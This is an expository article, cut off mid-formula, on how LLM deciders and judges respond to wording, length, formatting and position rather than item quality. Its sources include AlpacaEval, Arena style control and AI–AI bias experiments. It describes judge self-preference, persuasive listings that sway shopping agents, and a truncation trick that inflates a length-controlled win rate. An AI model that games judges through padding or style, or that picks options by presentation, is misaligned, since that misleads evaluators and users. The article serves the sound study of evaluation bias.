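# Separating presentation effects from substantive judgment when language models choose between options

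## Items, descriptions and the effect of presentation

Large language models increasingly make choices on people's behalf, such as when they recommend products, screen job applications or grade the output of other models. The model usually has only a written description of each option, often by someone with a stake in the outcome. Researchers have therefore begun to test how much these choices depend on the option itself and how much on the way it is described. Shopping is the plainest case. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, though only 23% trusted it to handle the transaction.

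Suppose a shopping assistant sees two listings for the same steel kettle, with the same $40 price, capacity and two-year guarantee. One seller gives these facts as a bare list, the other works them into a warm paragraph about slow mornings and good tea, and the assistant picks the second listing. The *item*, the thing being chosen, is the same in both listings. Only the *description*, the text through which the model sees the item, differs. If the wording caused this choice, that is a *presentation effect*, a change in the choice caused by changing the description, label or layout while the item and its stated facts stay the same. Now suppose one listing is for a different kettle with a five-year guarantee, and only that number changes in the text. If the choice changes, that is a *substantive effect*, a change in the choice caused by changing the item while the presentation stays the same.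 The model making the choice is the *decider*, and two descriptions of one item offered as if they were two options form an *identical-item pair*.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added single sentences to product listings and distinguished sentences that add to the stated facts from those that only reword them. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" is new information, if true, and a sensible buyer might give it some weight, so a test that uses customer counts measures the effects of information and presentation together. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" carry the same information, so a decider that treats them differently is responding only to the wording.

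The same problem occurs whenever a model compares texts. An *LLM judge* is a language model that compares or scores texts, often other models' answers. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to assess the relevance of Bing search results; the models are attractive because they are fast and cheap. A *reward model* gives a text a numerical score, which developers use to train or rank language models. If a reward model favors certain phrasing, any model trained on its scores can learn the same preference.

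*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. Dietz and colleagues call it "LLM Narcissism" and attribute it to judges scoring text higher when it resembles what they would have generated. They write that GPT-4 may favour answers from systems built on GPT-4 even where human assessors see no meaningful difference in quality. The comparison with human assessors matters because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right about some of them.

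### A method borrowed from hiring research

The basic experiment is older than language models. Economists and sociologists studying discrimination in hiring had a similar problem, because two real applicants differ in many ways that an employer can see and a researcher cannot. They developed the correspondence experiment, which sends employers matched fictitious applications that differ in the characteristic under test, usually signalled by the applicant's name.

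In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They assigned names at random, so the same résumé sometimes went out under a White-sounding name and sometimes under an African American-sounding one. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American-sounding names. They estimated that a White-sounding name increased callbacks by as much as eight extra years of experience would. Carlsson and Rooth (2007) ran the same kind of test in *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data*, and applications with Swedish names received 50% more callbacks than equally skilled ones with Middle Eastern names.

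In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) credit the Swedish experiment as the model for their own, in which language models choose between items described by a person and items described by a language model. Their one change was to remove the explicit marker, which in the Swedish experiment was the name on the application. Nothing in their listings identified the writer, so any signal had to come through the prose.

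In the hiring experiments, letter style was something to control for. *Correspondence Tests*, an encyclopedia article on the method, explains that researchers regularly swapped the letter styles between the two candidates so that the effect of a better letter would not be mistaken for the effect of a name. Much of the work on language models tests the style itself, so the researcher has to rewrite most of the words while keeping everything else the same. This is harder than swapping a name, because it is easy to drop, add or sharpen a fact when rewriting a paragraph.

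Two old objections to the hiring studies also apply when their method is used on language models. The first is that a name may convey more than race, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this against birth records and found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who chose it. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) discusses the second, an argument by the economists Heckman and Siegelman that groups may differ in the spread of their unobserved qualities even when the applications are matched. An employer who calls only people likely to meet a high standard could then treat two identical applications differently while believing both groups equal on average. A sparse kettle listing raises the same difficulty, since it may leave the decider less sure of the omitted details.

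### The two effects as differences

The definitions become sharper in symbols. Fix the rival option and the wording of the question. Let Y(i, d, p, u) equal 1 if the decider picks the option under study and 0 if it picks the rival, where i is the item, d its description, p its position in the list and u the element of chance in a single run. Writing E for the average over positions and runs:

Presentation effect = E[Y(i, d′, p, u)] − E[Y(i, d, p, u)]

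Substantive effect = E[Y(i′, d, p, u)] − E[Y(i, d, p, u)]

Only the description changes in the upper line, from d to d′, and only the item changes in the lower one. Statisticians call the quantities inside the brackets potential outcomes, meaning what the decider would do under each condition, whether or not anyone tries it. With human deciders, a researcher normally sees only one of them, because an employer who has read a résumé under the name Emily cannot read it afresh under the name Lakisha. A language model can read the second version in a new session with no memory of the first, so the paired design is much cheaper and more exact than in hiring research.

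The model gets its information about an item only from the text, so changing the item always means changing some of the text. In practice, "the same description" means the same template with one fact changed, such as the guarantee on a kettle.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) specify such a choice function in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock online shop, placed eight products in random order and varied their prices, ratings and promotional tags. They modelled each product's appeal to the shopping agent as a sum of terms for position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product and a random draw. In this model, the agent picks the product with the highest total. This is a logit model, and its terms add on the log-odds scale.

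An option's odds of winning are its wins divided by its losses, so an option that wins 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons, each option has a hidden score, and the difference between two options' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note that this model underlies both reward modelling and evaluations by LLM judges.

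Take two kettles, one better than the other. With equally plain descriptions the better one wins 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 (log-odds 1.39). Separately, a polished description beats a plain one 70% of the time when the kettle behind both is the same, which is odds of 7/3 (log-odds 0.85). If the two influences simply add, the other cases follow:

| Descriptions | Odds for the better kettle | Its share of choices |
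|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 4 | 80% |
| Only the rival polished | 4 ÷ 7/3 = 12/7 | 63% |
| Only the better kettle polished | 4 × 7/3 = 28/3 | 90% |

So a decider can clearly prefer the polished description when the kettles are identical and still choose the better kettle most of the time when only the worse one has the polished description. Identical kettles give the decider nothing else to go on, so even a weak influence can determine the choice. In this example, polish would have to win more than 80% of identical-item pairs before the decider chose the worse kettle more often than the better one. A researcher who has measured only the 70% cannot tell whether presentation overrides quality, because that also depends on how often the better kettle wins when the descriptions are equally polished. The table also shows that the size of an effect in percentage points depends on the pair being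 compared. The same polish shifts the choice by 20 points between identical kettles, 17 when it favours the worse kettle and 10 when it favours the better one.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between two software tools for a task, each described in a short listing. Adding several kinds of praise to a tool's listing raised its share of picks by about 43 percentage points. Yet neither model ever picked a tool that did not cover the region or language the task required, with or without praise. When the requirement was a numeric limit, praise did shift some picks to tools that could not do the job.

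Additivity is an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied both names and résumé quality, which allows a rough check. Better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to nearly 11% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African American names. The odds of a callback rose by roughly 30% for White names and 9% for African American names, whereas additivity would require equal increases. But the 9% estimate is noisy enough that the true increase could also be 30%.

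Language models' choices may not reflect a single set of underlying scores at all. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotopes, and tested whether any single set of hidden scores plus independent noise could produce the results. In nearly all cases it could not. One model, deciding whom a runaway car should hit, chose the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over the old woman, but then strongly chose the old woman over the athlete, a cycle that no ranking can produce. The 63% and 90% are best read as what to expect if choices do come from such scores plus independent noise, and only an experiment that varies item and description together can check them.

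### Order, wording and chance

Three things besides the item and the description can move a choice, and every design has to deal with them.

The order of the options is the most troublesome presentation effect. With identical listings, the models in Wang's main experiment picked the first tool about 72 points more often than the second. The direction of the effect also varies. In an exploratory run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second slot. Allouah and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of the page before an update and the top row after it. They also found that telling a model to ignore position helped little.

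The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average. Averaging stops position from favouring either description, but it also hides how strong the preference is. Suppose position alone settles a share f of the cases, and in the rest the decider prefers the polished description with probability q. Since the polished description comes first half the time, it wins half of the cases that position settles:

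observed share = f/2 + (1 − f)q

Laurito and colleagues give an example in which f = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The observed share is 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58, so a 90% preference looks like a mild one. As f approaches 1, the observed share approaches 50% whatever the value of q, and Buecheler and colleagues warn that such a result looks exactly like indifference.

In the formula, f is the share of cases that position settles. It is easy to confuse with the share in which the first option wins, which is larger because the first option also wins half of the remaining cases. With f = 0.8, the first option wins 90% of the time. A researcher who observes the first option winning 80% of the time should therefore use f = 0.6, and the same q of 0.9 then gives an observed share of 66%.

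The value of f is not fixed for a given model. It can be estimated directly from the gap between the first slot's share and the second's. For the smaller of Wang's two models, that gap was 72 points with identical listings, 47 with equivalent ones and zero when a coverage limit decided the choice. When the praised tool had too small a numeric limit, the gap reversed to 71 points in favour of the second slot. An f measured on one set of pairs therefore cannot be used to correct the results from another. The value of q describes only the cases that position did not decide, which may well be those where the decider saw the clearest difference, so it would be rash to read the 90% as the preference over all pairs.

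The wording of the question is easier to overlook. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment on simulated university admissions in which GPT-4 admitted 78% of candidates when the question was framed around rejecting them and 37.5% when it was framed around admitting them. The candidates' merits did not explain the difference. A preference measured with one prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold for other prompts until they are tested. Chawla and colleagues tested every pair with four wordings and in both orders, and Buecheler and colleagues repeated some of their tests with four paraphrases of the task. Laurito and colleagues used one selection prompt for each kind of item and left alternative prompts to later work.

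Language models normally draw their answers at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can bring different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how widely they draw. Buecheler and colleagues ran each product pair 24 times at each price. With 24 runs and a true share of one half, the standard error is still about 10 percentage points, so one pair gives only a rough estimate. More runs would shrink that error, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing only six product pairs for headphones and six for coffee machines. Buecheler and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole pairs, and they caution that with so few pairs the intervals may still be too narrow.

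### Forced choices and informative style

Most of these experiments also require an answer. In *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, the product prompt required the model to choose only one option even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". If a decider with no preference chooses at random, the result moves toward 50%. Chawla and colleagues account for this with a formula of the same form as the one for position, in which a fair coin determines some share of the comparisons and the hidden scores determine the rest.

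A slight but consistent preference can mislead more than random tie-breaking. Suppose a model leans very slightly toward the warm kettle listing, and the researcher has set the temperature to zero, so that the model returns its most probable answer each time. If the order of the listings does not interfere, the model chooses the warm one in every run. The result is a 100% preference for what may be a near-tie, and more runs would only make it look firmer. An option to answer "no preference" would distinguish a near-tie from a strong preference, if the model uses it sensibly. The human research assistants in Laurito and colleagues' study had that option and used it in roughly 8% to 14% of comparisons, but the models did not have it, so the human and model percentages are not quite comparable. If a model chooses between two identical kettles at the same price by how polished their listings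 are, the buyer loses nothing, but the seller with the plain listing loses the sale.

Responding to style is not a mistake when the writing is part of what is being judged. Someone hiring a copywriter should read the cover letter for its prose. Laurito and colleagues concede a version of this point for scientific papers, since an abstract's style may be a fair sample of the paper's. A well-written listing does not make a kettle boil any better, but a person or model choosing between kettles might still infer that careless sellers write careless listings. That inference is reasonable unless they have information showing that the kettles are the same.

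Laurito and colleagues accept that their design cannot fully exclude legitimate signals of quality in the prose, so they use human choices as a check. They argue that if style carries real evidence about the item, people should respond to it too, so the strength of the human preference gives a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference is justified. The check is reasonable but fallible, because people may miss signals that a model picks up. In the 2024 version, the researchers allow that language models may be "superhuman" shoppers.

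Item and description are harder still to separate for LLM judges, because the answer being judged is both at once. An answer can be made clearer without changing its claims, and clarity is part of what makes an answer good for a reader who wants an explanation. A preference for the clearer version is therefore a presentation effect if the judge was asked to grade correctness, but a legitimate judgment if it was asked to grade helpfulness. Researchers have to choose between these criteria before they run the comparison.

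## Regression on comparisons already collected

The easiest way to look for presentation effects is to analyze the large collections of choices between texts that evaluation projects already hold. A researcher can measure a surface feature of each text, usually its length, and estimate how strongly it correlates with being chosen. The best-known examples come from leaderboards, whose operators worried that a model might rank higher simply by writing longer answers.

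### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction, an LLM judge compares an answer from the evaluated model with one from a baseline model and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The evaluated model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo served as both judge and baseline.

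*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length changed the win rate. When they told the baseline model to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. It rose to 64.3% when they told the model to give as much detail as possible.

Their remedy was a logistic regression on the judge's decisions. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x:

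log-odds that m wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

The first term is the overall difference in strength between the two models. In the length term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length goes with winning. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so additional length matters less as the difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, since a model may be weak at coding and strong elsewhere.

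To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other estimates and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose that for one answer the length term is 0.5 and the other two terms are 0.3 and −0.1. The log-odds are 0.7, which is a 67% chance of winning. Without the length term they are 0.2, or 55%. The 55% is the predicted chance that the judge would prefer this answer if both answers were equally long. The method doesn't test this prediction by rewriting answers to equal length and showing them to the judge.

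After this adjustment, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed versions. Models with short answers gained the most. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places, while several open models with long answers dropped 8.

The adjusted rankings were also closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may like long answers too, so the adjusted ranking could still reflect presentation effects. The closer agreement may only mean that the judge rewarded length more than people did.

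### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The results therefore describe human preferences, but the same regression works on the choices of an LLM judge.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score, β, for each language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, added terms for style:

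log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z's compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalized the result. Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is trivial between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the γ's together with the models' scores, and the leaderboard ranks models on the scores alone.

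Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit on the normalized length scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28, which would take two evenly matched models from 50–50 to about 56–44. That is a modest effect for a single vote, but many models had nearly equal scores, so the ranking in August 2024 changed quite a lot:

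| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May API version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank rises when the regression adjusts for length, falls when it adjusts for formatting, and stays the same when it adjusts for both. Its "style-free" rank therefore depends on which features the regression treats as style.

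Arena's adjustment has since changed. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for search-assisted answers went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there. The changelog records no such change for the main text leaderboard. In May 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, Arena added two more terms. They correct for voters' tendency to pick the answer on the left and for the advantage a model had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

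Correcting for the left-hand side is about as safe as an adjustment can be, since an answer's side of the screen has nothing to do with its quality. Correcting for company is less safe, because a model might really continue a conversation better when a closely related model began it, and correcting for length is even more doubtful.

### Citations, names and numbers

Two studies from 2026 apply regression to the choices of language models. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) asked whether the citations in an answer to a scientific question correlate with its chances of winning. Their main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs of answers between which human researchers had a clear preference. They gave the same pairs, in both orders, to four open-weight judges: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, which was trained specifically as a reward model.

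The mixed-effects regression estimates an average effect for each feature while letting the effect vary between groups, such as subjects or pairs of models. Citation diversity is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources and low when it cites a few repeatedly. Unique content is the share of an answer's meaning that the other answer does not cover, as estimated by a text-similarity program. The figures below show the percentage-point change in an answer's probability of winning when each feature increases by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

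| Feature | Humans | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.78* | +7.47* | +5.15* | +6.18* | +7.04* |
| Number of citations | −3.55* | −2.07* | +1.41 | −0.44 | −12.82* |
| Length | −1.21 | +10.13* | +11.07* | +9.35* | −0.04 |
| Unique content | +4.21* | +11.30* | +13.52* | +18.00* | +9.17* |

Three of the judges clearly favored longer answers, while the human researchers did not. Skywork had no length preference but strongly tended to pick answers with fewer citations, and an average over all the LLM judges would have hidden both facts.

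The human result for length did not hold in the second dataset, ResearchQA, which has only 169 usable pairs. There, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 21-point increase in the chance that a human chose the answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the annotators, the procedure or the answers being compared. A more specific possible cause is which model wrote each answer, because every ResearchQA pair compares GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the regression does not control for this. If one model tended to write answers that were both longer and better, the length coefficient would reflect its advantage in quality.

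Hou and colleagues state that their coefficients are correlations. They also ran a small experiment in which they damaged the reference list under one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer itself. Random wrong years, impossible future years and scrambled titles each reduced every judge's preference for the damaged answer by 6 to 20 points. Shuffling the web links among the references reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. These effects are causal because the researchers made the changes themselves, but they are not pure presentation effects, since a wrong year is a false statement. Every judge penalized random wrong years more than future ones, which is hard to explain if the judges were checking whether the references made sense.

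Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used much simpler material in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. Five models chose between two numbers or two baby names, and four of them also chose between two fictional cities. For each kind of item, each model saw about 200 pairs, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of about 20,000 comparisons. The researchers then related the choices to 29 features, such as length, alphabetical order and the share of soft "bouba" sounds as opposed to sharp "kiki" ones.

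The models picked the higher number 70% to 79% of the time. Names beginning with a vowel won 60% to 76% of their comparisons with names that did not. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked which item it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically. A coefficient that pools all 50 wordings can therefore differ from the effect under most of them.

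A number has no description separate from itself, so these are mostly preferences about the items, apart from the effects of order and question wording. The study is mainly useful here as a test of regression. Blumer and colleagues built new "minimal pairs", which differed in one feature and were otherwise as similar as possible, and compared the models' choices with the regression's predictions. The correlation was 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of about 5 and 8 percentage points.

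The raw win rates would have been a much worse guide. Multiples of 10 won between 37% and 52% of their original comparisons, depending on the model, which looks like indifference or mild dislike. In the minimal pairs, they won 81% to 85%. The raw rates were probably lower because the models tended to pick primes and numbers with high digit sums, and a multiple of 10 is never prime and ends in a zero, which keeps its digit sum down.

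So regression can recover real effects. But numbers are close to an ideal case, because a researcher can measure their features exactly and easily find numbers with most combinations of those features. Regression is harder to apply to paragraphs, because nobody can list all of a paragraph's features.

### When length carries substance

Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's decision. That description fits if the extra words are padding. But if an answer is longer because it contains more useful points, adjusting for length removes part of what the judge was supposed to reward.

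An invented example shows how bad this can get. Imagine a judge that pays no attention to length and cares only about valid points, each of which triples an answer's odds of winning. Every point takes 50 words to make. On a third of the questions the new model makes the same number of points as the baseline, on a third it makes one more, and on a third two more:

| Extra valid points | Extra words | Odds of winning | Win rate |
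|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 90% |

The new model wins about 72% of the time overall, entirely on merit. A regression with one term for the model and one for length (leaving out the tanh to keep the arithmetic simple) fits these results perfectly, with a model term of zero and odds that triple with every 50 extra words. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%. The adjustment therefore removes all of the new model's real advantage and wrongly attributes it to a strong length preference, when the judge has none.

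A judge that favored padding could produce the same word counts and win rates, so no regression on those two columns can tell the two judges apart, however many comparisons it uses. Counting the valid points would not help in this example either, because points and words always rise together. The researcher would need some padded answers and some dense ones, and could write them if the existing data had none.

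Real data show a less extreme problem in the same direction. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Later experiments that rewrite answers to change only their length suggest that naive estimates overstate length effects in reward models. AlpacaEval's figures have the same ambiguity. Even after adjustment, the deliberately concise answers won only 41.9% of the time against ordinary ones, perhaps because the adjustment was too weak or because the concise answers left out something useful.

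Unmeasured style causes the opposite error, because the model's score then counts style as substance. If voters like a model's confident tone and the regression has no term for tone, it overstates the model's ability. Adding terms helps, but it also changes the meaning of the existing ones. In the Arena data, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression covered formatting alone and 0.031 once it included length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with longer answers. Each new term can also bring back the first error, treating substance as style. Arena concedes this about sentiment, since a more positive answer may also be a better one. Statistical models that try to separate self-preference from quality are subject to both errors.

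The regression also has to extrapolate when a model's bad answers are nearly all short, because the data then contain almost no bad answers of normal length. Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate, without safeguards, was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that full-length answers would do well.

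Their safeguard was a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. This brought the figure down to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. A simpler method, which averages the win rates among longer and shorter answers, did worse, with a gain of 40.8 points from the same trick. The penalty is sensible, but it favors weakness over length by assumption, because the data cannot show which one explains the poor results.

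By itself, regression can support only a description of associations or a ranking under a stated adjustment. For example, it can show that Skywork tended to pick answers with fewer citations, or that GPT-4o mini ranked 11th in August 2024 after adjustment for length and three kinds of formatting. Concluding that GPT-4o mini owed five places to its style also requires assuming that its longer, more heavily formatted answers were no more useful to voters. LMSYS called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

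## One item described twice

A regression on existing comparisons can only estimate what would happen if two texts differed in style alone. An experimenter can test this more directly by having the model choose between two descriptions of the same item (an identical-item pair). Differences in item quality then can't explain the choice. But the two descriptions may still give different facts about the item, and most disputes about these experiments concern this possibility.

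### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, modelled on the Swedish hiring study. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, using the sellers' text, the papers' abstracts and Wikipedia's plot summaries. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote another description of each item. The same five models then acted as deciders, giving 25 combinations of writer and decider for each kind of item.

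The writing models got their facts differently for each kind of item. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a structured list of details and features. The writing model saw only the product's title and this list, and had to turn them into an advertisement that would attract buyers. According to the notes in their code repository, Laurito and colleagues added the extra step because, in early trials, models that worked from the title alone produced descriptions with different features from the original. The researchers also worried that models working from the seller's full text would pick up its style.

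For papers, the writing model read everything except the abstract. Without a word limit, its abstracts would have been two to three times as long as the originals, so the researchers put one in the prompt, which made the lengths roughly equal. For films, the model received only the title and year and had to supply the plot from memory.

A deciding model then read both descriptions and recommended one product from a marketplace, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy. It answered in its own words, and a second query extracted the choice from the answer. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and left out answers that made no clear choice. Some models gave many such answers, including GPT-3.5, which gave them in 44 of 220 product comparisons.

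Thirteen research assistants made the same kinds of choices, six for each kind of item. They did not know who had written each description, and the model-written ones they saw came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

| Items | Writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
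| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The product results hold across deciders, not just for one or two unusual ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the experiment's public files and found that every decider chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. Across all 25 combinations, deciders chose the model-written text an average of 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

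The order of the descriptions strongly affected some of the models making the choice. When GPT-4 had written the model-generated description, Llama chose the first product 73% of the time and GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time, while Qwen chose the first paper only 40% of the time. Averaging over both orders may therefore still understate some of the underlying preferences.

### From preference to bias

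Laurito and colleagues define bias as the amount by which models' preference for model-written text exceeds people's. They assume that both descriptions have the same content, so a decider that keeps choosing one of them must be either treating its style as evidence of a better item or responding to the style for its own sake, and neither helps the user. To allow for style that carries real evidence, they treat the human rate as a rough ceiling on how much of the preference is justified. With GPT-4's product descriptions, the models exceeded this ceiling by 53 percentage points.

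The assumption of equal content is most plausible for products, but even there it may not hold. GPT-4 may have dropped a useful fact when it made the list, which would put the model-written description at a disadvantage. The writing model may also have added or exaggerated a benefit, which the instruction to attract buyers encouraged, and this would give its description an advantage.

With papers, the writing model could choose its facts from the whole text. It might mention a result missing from the paper's own abstract, and someone compiling a literature review could reasonably care about that. With films, the two descriptions had no common source of facts. A model might misremember the plot or make the film sound like a different and better one, so the film results are weak evidence of a presentation effect. The largest preference appeared for products, where the researchers controlled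 the facts most carefully. This is somewhat reassuring, although advertising copy also leaves the most room for persuasion.

The human panel also has weaknesses. Laurito and colleagues hired the assistants through an online job board and describe the comparison as preliminary. With only six people per kind of item, one or two who disliked advertising language could noticeably lower the product figure. That alone can't explain the 53-point gap for products, but the gaps of 17 points for papers and 12 for films (again with GPT-4 as the writer) are much less certain. For films described by GPT-3.5, there was practically no gap.

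The 53-point gap also combines two preferences. Compared with an even split, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 39 points more often and the people chose them 14 points less often. If the facts were equal, both preferences are presentation effects, and about a quarter of the gap comes from the people's preference for the sellers' prose.

People are not a neutral standard in general, either. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) reports that 556 people, like a panel of language models, rated the same text differently depending on whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Laurito and colleagues' human assistants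 saw no labels, but some may have recognized a chatbot's prose and disliked it, which would lower the supposed ceiling for reasons unrelated to the product.

A researcher doesn't need the panel to find out whether the description changed the choice, only equal facts and a comparison with 50%. Judging whether the decider was wrong to respond to the description requires some standard of a good choice, and a few panelists' preferences are a poor substitute for knowing how the choices turned out.

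The paper abstracts show why that second question is difficult. If an abstract's style is a fair sample of the paper's, choosing the better abstract is a sensible policy for ordinary pairs of papers. The policy can't help in this experiment because both abstracts describe the same paper, but the decider isn't told this, and the prompt asks it to recommend one paper. The experiment can't show whether the policy works elsewhere, which depends on how strongly the quality of abstracts correlates with the quality of papers. It would work less well if most authors had a language model write their abstracts, since the style would then reveal little about the author's care.

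In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) accepted the main finding but questioned its interpretation. Laurito and colleagues had compared their results with discrimination based on identity, yet no text in the experiment stated who had written it, so the models might have responded to superficial patterns of style without recognizing an AI author. Yu also suggested that the human texts might be less polished, and that models trained to imitate effective communication might prefer model-written text because it communicates well.

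Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human texts were not amateur work, because online sellers often hire professional writers and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. This helps their case only a little, since a professional can still write a dull listing. Their better argument comes from the panel. If GPT-4's product descriptions were simply better written, the assistants on the panel should have preferred them too, but they chose the sellers' versions. For papers and films the assistants did lean toward GPT-4's text, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference there.

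They largely conceded the point about identity, saying that it was mainly a useful way to think about the design and that one could equally describe the result as a "halo effect", in which an AI style improves the decider's opinion of whatever the text describes. That description seems safer, because it matches what the experiment varied and does not require the decider to have any idea who wrote the text. On effective communication, they asked what "effective" could mean if the standard is no longer communication with people. Saying that models are better than people at communicating with models only restates the concern, because a person who writes without a model would still lose the sale.

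### A shared preference or self-preference?

A preference for model-written text is easy to mistake for a model's preference for its own text. Landymore reported in *New Research Finds That ChatGPT Secretly Has a Deep Anti-Human Bias* that GPT-4 had the strongest bias toward "its own stuff". GPT-4's product descriptions won most of their comparisons, but they won with all five deciders, not just GPT-4.

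To see the difference, suppose that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge each other's descriptions as well as their own, always against a description by a person. These invented figures show how often the model-written version wins:

| Writer | GPT-3.5 decides | GPT-4 decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 90% |

In this example, neither model shows any self-preference. GPT-4 chooses its own text 90% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chooses GPT-4's text just as often, because GPT-4 is a better writer by both models' standards. On average, the models choose their own text 77.5% of the time and each other's text at the same rate.

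Żatuchin applied the same logic to the real results, using 21,828 valid choices. For each combination of a writer i and a decider j, the analysis models the share of choices that went to the model-written text:

share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ · [i = j] + error

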